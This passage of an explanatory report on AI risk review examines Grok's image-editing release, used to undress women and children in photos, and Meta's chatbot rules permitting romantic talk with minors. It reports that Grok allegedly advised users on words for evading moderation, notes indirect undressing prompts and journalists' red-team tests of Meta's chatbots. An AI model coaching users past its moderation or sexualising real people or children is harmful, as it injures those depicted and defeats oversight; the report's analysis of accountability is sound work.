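Two people can review what remains in about a day. One of them should be someone who didn't build the feature and who has the right to say no. They go through the 20 worst rows, which takes about five hours, and pay an outside lawyer to check the ones that could be prohibited. They then spend the afternoon trying to break the product and filling in a one-page record. A few hundred attempts can't rule out a failure rate of around 1%, so they should start with a few hundred users and look at every blocked request.

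Buying a model from a larger developer saves some of this work, because the model usually comes with safeguards. The small company still has to test them inside its own app and may have a provider's duties under the AI Act.

Independence is the hardest thing to reproduce. Two founders who have put their savings into the product will find it hard to block its launch. They could swap reviews with another start-up, each sending an engineer to attack the other's product for an afternoon. The visiting engineer has no shares in the company and can leave a written objection that the founders must answer before they launch.

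## Two cases: Grok's image editing and Meta's chatbot rules

Marlpit's decision record is invented, but two real companies have had to defend similar decisions. In December 2025, xAI began letting every user of X alter photographs with its chatbot Grok, and regulators are still investigating whether anyone assessed the risk first. Meta did review the rules for its chatbots, but according to Reuters, several departments approved them even though the rules allowed romantic conversations with children.

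### From release to restrictions

All users got access to Grok's image editing in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit cited in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could tag Grok's account under somebody else's post and ask it to change the picture, according to a similar, later lawsuit by Oregon, described in Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). By early January, people were using the feature to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

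The UK's online-safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain what it was doing to protect users. X met the deadline. On 9 January, image generation and editing with Grok on X became available only to paying subscribers. Virginia says the change "simply made that generation profitable". Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

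On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. xAI also said it had blocked users from generating images of people in such clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Two days later, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of these images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, California Attorney General, 2026).

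The restrictions probably helped. In a letter announced by the Illinois Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general acknowledged that the number of images appeared to have fallen, but asked for assurances that the safeguards would last. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users warned that the people pictured hadn't consented. Claims Journal reports that the company didn't address Reuters' detailed questions.

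### What the estimates count

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most widely quoted figures. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated between 29 December and 8 January, and estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images on X, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the group's rate of 190 sexualised images a minute is consistent with 11 days.

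The estimate for children is less certain than the total. If 23,000 of 4.6 million images appeared to show children, the sample must have contained about 100 such images. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the people or software judging ages may also have made mistakes.

Two smaller studies support the general picture. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined another 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 public requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. The Reuters count is very small, but it pairs requests with results, so it shows how often an ordinary request worked.

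None of these figures is a count of illegal images, since a sexualised picture can show a swimsuit, a consenting adult or somebody who doesn't exist. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, which treats an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition. Elon Musk's statement that he knew of no "naked underage images" by Grok, quoted in Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*, could mislead readers in the other direction. It could be true even if the group's estimate is right, because a child in a sexual pose may be wearing clothes.

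Oregon also points to an 88% rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the American clearing house, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. But the reports cover suspected child exploitation generally, not just Grok's pictures, and a company that starts searching harder will also report more.

### The duty to assess a change before making it

Both the EU and the UK already required X to consider a change like this in advance. Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before deploying any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment covers related systems and the ways people use the service, so a platform can't limit it to the feature's intended use.

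Article 35 then requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The platform must keep its supporting documents for three years, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains that under Article 42 the platform sends each report to the Commission as soon as it is complete and publishes it later, within three months of receiving an audit. So if X assessed Grok's editing before the December release, the Commission should have the report, and X should still have the supporting documents.

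The British duty is worded more broadly. Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services to carry out a new illegal-content risk assessment, covering the effects of the proposed change, "before making any significant change" to their design or operation. This duty took effect in March 2025, about nine months before the release, and applies to much smaller services than the EU duty does.

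Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. In Grok's case, the harm depends largely on how many people can alter a stranger's picture and how many will see the result. A company could argue that giving more people an existing feature isn't a significant change, since the code stays the same, but that argument looks weak for Grok.

The British duty also has a large gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another through the service. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate whether Grok's standalone app created illegal images. A fake nude that Grok posts on X can fall under the illegal-content duties, but the same picture made privately in the app may not. On that reading, Marlpit's photo editor would probably fall outside those duties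 until Marlpit added a public gallery.

### What the regulators are examining

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X submitted a special risk report before deployment (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening a case doesn't prejudge the result (Advanced Television, *EC probes Grok, X*).

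The best public evidence against X comes from its own reports. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk assessments X has published mentions Grok as a potential risk, although Grok launched in 2023. One classes the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

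This makes it less likely that X carried out a proper assessment before December, but doesn't prove that it didn't. A special report on image editing might exist without appearing in the annual ones, and platforms can remove confidential material from the versions they publish.

A written report might not be enough. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had produced four annual risk reports for each service, but the Commission found that it hadn't properly assessed the severity and probability of the risk or the specific tactics that scammers use. If the Commission applies the same test to X, a general rating for CSAM wouldn't be enough. X would have to show that it considered how people might use Grok to undress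 somebody and how often they would succeed.

Ofcom has narrowed its case to focus on illegal content. Its researchers audited X and Grok in February and March using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. They found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and in October Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case is still open, with no findings on either set of duties and another update due before the end of the year.

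If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, the UK's data-protection regulator opened a separate investigation into both X and xAI. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful edits, so it may be able to address some issues that Ofcom can't.

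The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) quotes experts who doubt that the Commission will act forcefully. It also cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the Commission president's office delayed the investigation during a tariff dispute with the US.

Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed its new ban on undressing tools when it could have enforced the rules it already had. This is a fair question for X, since the duty to assess the feature existed years before the feature. But that duty applies only to the biggest platforms, whereas the new ban would also cover Marlpit or an undressing app with 100,000 users.

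### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over Grok's images. The defendants are SpaceX and several of its companies, because SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Both states are suing under consumer-protection laws, so their cases depend heavily on whether the companies misled people about Grok's safety. The states don't have to prove that anyone skipped a particular review.

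Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate attack testing before release, filters on requests and pictures, independent evaluations, and effective monitoring of the tricks people used to get past its limits. According to The Record, Virginia alleges a deliberate choice, saying that Musk led a strategy of using sexual content to set Grok apart and that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users.

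Virginia also quotes the standing instructions that xAI had published for Grok. These told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. The state's investigators also say Grok advised users which words to avoid to get past its moderation.

No court has ruled on any of this, and OPB notes that both complaints rely heavily on press investigations. They therefore add little new evidence for their length. The exceptions are Virginia's own tests and the published instructions. But the instructions are poor evidence about the whole system, because a filter outside the model could still have blocked what they allowed.

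In a reply that didn't address the lawsuits directly, the company called sexual images of children abhorrent and blamed users who were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly to tighten Grok's protections, and that classifiers check every request before Grok generates an image and every image afterwards. It has sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM.

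Some users surely worked hard to get the worst pictures, but this can't easily explain the requests Reuters counted on 2 January, which people made openly on X and which often worked. The statement also describes the classifiers in the present tense, so it doesn't establish whether they were running at the time of the wider release in December 2025.

Other cases may produce more evidence. A woman filed a proposed class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), on 23 January, and the City of Baltimore filed its *Complaint* (2026) in March under a city consumer-protection ordinance. More than a dozen people are suing over images of themselves, according to Claims Journal. In a British case brought by the member of Parliament Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious pictures can't breach anyone's privacy. That argument might work for a cartoon, but it is weak for a realistic picture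 that all of a woman's colleagues have seen.

### The record that Grok's release needed

The review before the December release seems to have failed. The Commission and Ofcom are examining that review, and Oregon's allegation about testing concerns the same period.

The warning signs were public. In May 2025, the technology site 404 Media reported that Grok was responding to "remove her clothes" on X with pictures of women in underwear or bikinis. In August, a reporter for The Verge tried the "spicy" setting of Grok's video generator and got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Anyone compiling a use inventory that autumn could easily have found both articles. The company may have had few people to compile one. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

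A useful decision record would have stated that any user could alter a stranger's photograph and that Grok would publish the result underneath the original, where the stranger's friends and employer might see it. It would have cited the two articles as evidence that people would do this. It would also have given the share of undressing requests that succeeded in tests, including indirect ones such as "put her in dental floss", and an estimate of how many people would try.

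It should also have named someone who could switch editing off, and a level of misuse at which that person had to act. Marlpit reconsiders its decision after 1,000 attempts in a month. At 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced 1,000 in a little over five minutes, although not all of them were attempts to undress a real person. X announced its main restriction on 14 January, 16 days after the campaign group's sample period began.

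Such a record may exist. xAI's staff could have missed the danger, or seen it and wrongly trusted their filters, or warned managers who released the feature anyway. Outsiders can't tell which, because they haven't seen the test results or internal messages and don't know who approved the release. The American lawsuits may force the company to hand over these documents, whereas regulators often publish their conclusions without most of the supporting documents.

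### What Meta's rules allowed

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The standards were a minimum, and acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the document.

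These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The sample answers that Meta marked as acceptable included a romantic role-play with a user who had mentioned being in high school, and a reply praising the body of an eight-year-old. The standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Other sections of Meta's rules also allowed a chatbot to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a damaging claim about a living public figure if it added that the claim was untrue.

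Much of this was probably lawful in the US, where the CSAM statutes concern images and the Constitution protects much offensive speech. A lawyer who checked only whether each answer was illegal might therefore have approved it. But an adult-sounding chatbot flirting with a child is among the easiest lawful uses to refuse.

### Who approved the rules

According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or role-play romantically with children.

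A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualising children. He admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the revised document.

If Stone is right, Meta had a policy that banned this behaviour and a training guide that allowed it. Contractors who rated the chatbots' answers would presumably have followed the guide, since it gave them examples. But "erroneous" is a strange word for a general rule with several worked examples and an explicit limit at age 13, because somebody had thought about where to draw the line.

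The approvers may still not have noticed the examples. Reading 200 pages at two minutes a page takes almost seven hours, and a busy executive could easily have signed after reading a summary. They may also have read the examples and accepted them because they wanted the chatbots to be engaging, and we can't tell from the signatures which of these happened.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in a child-safety lawsuit against the company. The state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to chatbot companions even though safety staff had warned that the companions could have sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively and said the messages showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The messages concern access to the companions,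 not the wording of the standards, but they suggest that some employees saw the danger well before the public did.

### What Meta changed and what followed

The reaction was much quicker than it had been to most earlier reports about chatbots:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation and asks Meta for every draft of the standards |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn Meta and other AI companies that they will answer for knowingly harming children |
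| 29 August 2025 | Meta says it is training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and limits which AI characters they can use |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, orders seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026 |
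| December 2025 | The US Virgin Islands sues Meta over scams and child safety, and cites the chatbot standards |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters while it prepares a version with parental controls |

Few of these events are findings against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission's orders are for a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. California's legislature was considering its chatbot bill before the Reuters article, though the article strengthened the case for it.

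The Californian law also leaves much of the problem to companies. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users they know to be minors, or from telling those users to engage in sexual conduct. A romantic conversation that does neither might still be lawful, so Meta's own rules matter more to a 14-year-old user than the statute does. Newer guidelines for Meta's contractors, parts of which Business Insider published in September 2025, forbid romantic role-play with minors.

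Meta faces other proceedings that don't appear to be about its chatbots. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which opened on 6 October, concerns the company's assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. Ofcom's summary doesn't mention chatbots. The Commission's findings are about scam advertisements, not chatbots.

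### The record that Meta's rules needed

Meta's failure came at a different point from the one alleged at xAI. Meta had written rules, but they allowed answers that should have been prohibited, and whatever check the approvers made before signing did not catch this.

Meta also had a public warning. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that its journalists had posed as teenagers and got Meta's chatbots to take part in sexual role-play. Meta called the tests contrived, but it restricted some of this behaviour for accounts registered to minors. The report should have prompted Meta to review the section on children in its chatbot rules, but the offending examples were still there in August, when Reuters asked about them.

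For each rule about children, a decision record would have had to state the user, the behaviour and the reason for allowing it. "A 15-year-old may have a romantic conversation with the chatbot" is much harder to approve than a 200-page file, particularly if the record must also state what the child gains from it. The record should also have included the safety staff's objections and the name of anyone who overruled them.

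The approvers didn't need to read all 200 pages with equal care. Meta could have put the rules on children, self-harm and sexual content into a ten-page extract and required each approver to sign every example, which would have taken perhaps an hour. The signatures would also have made Meta's later explanation testable, because a signature beside an example shows that the approver was at least shown it.

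The public still doesn't know who wrote the passages, which approvers read them or what earlier drafts contained. It's also unclear how closely the chatbots followed the standards. The damage done by a rule that allowed romantic answers would depend on how often the chatbots gave them to children. Meta could work that out from its logs, but it hasn't published a figure.
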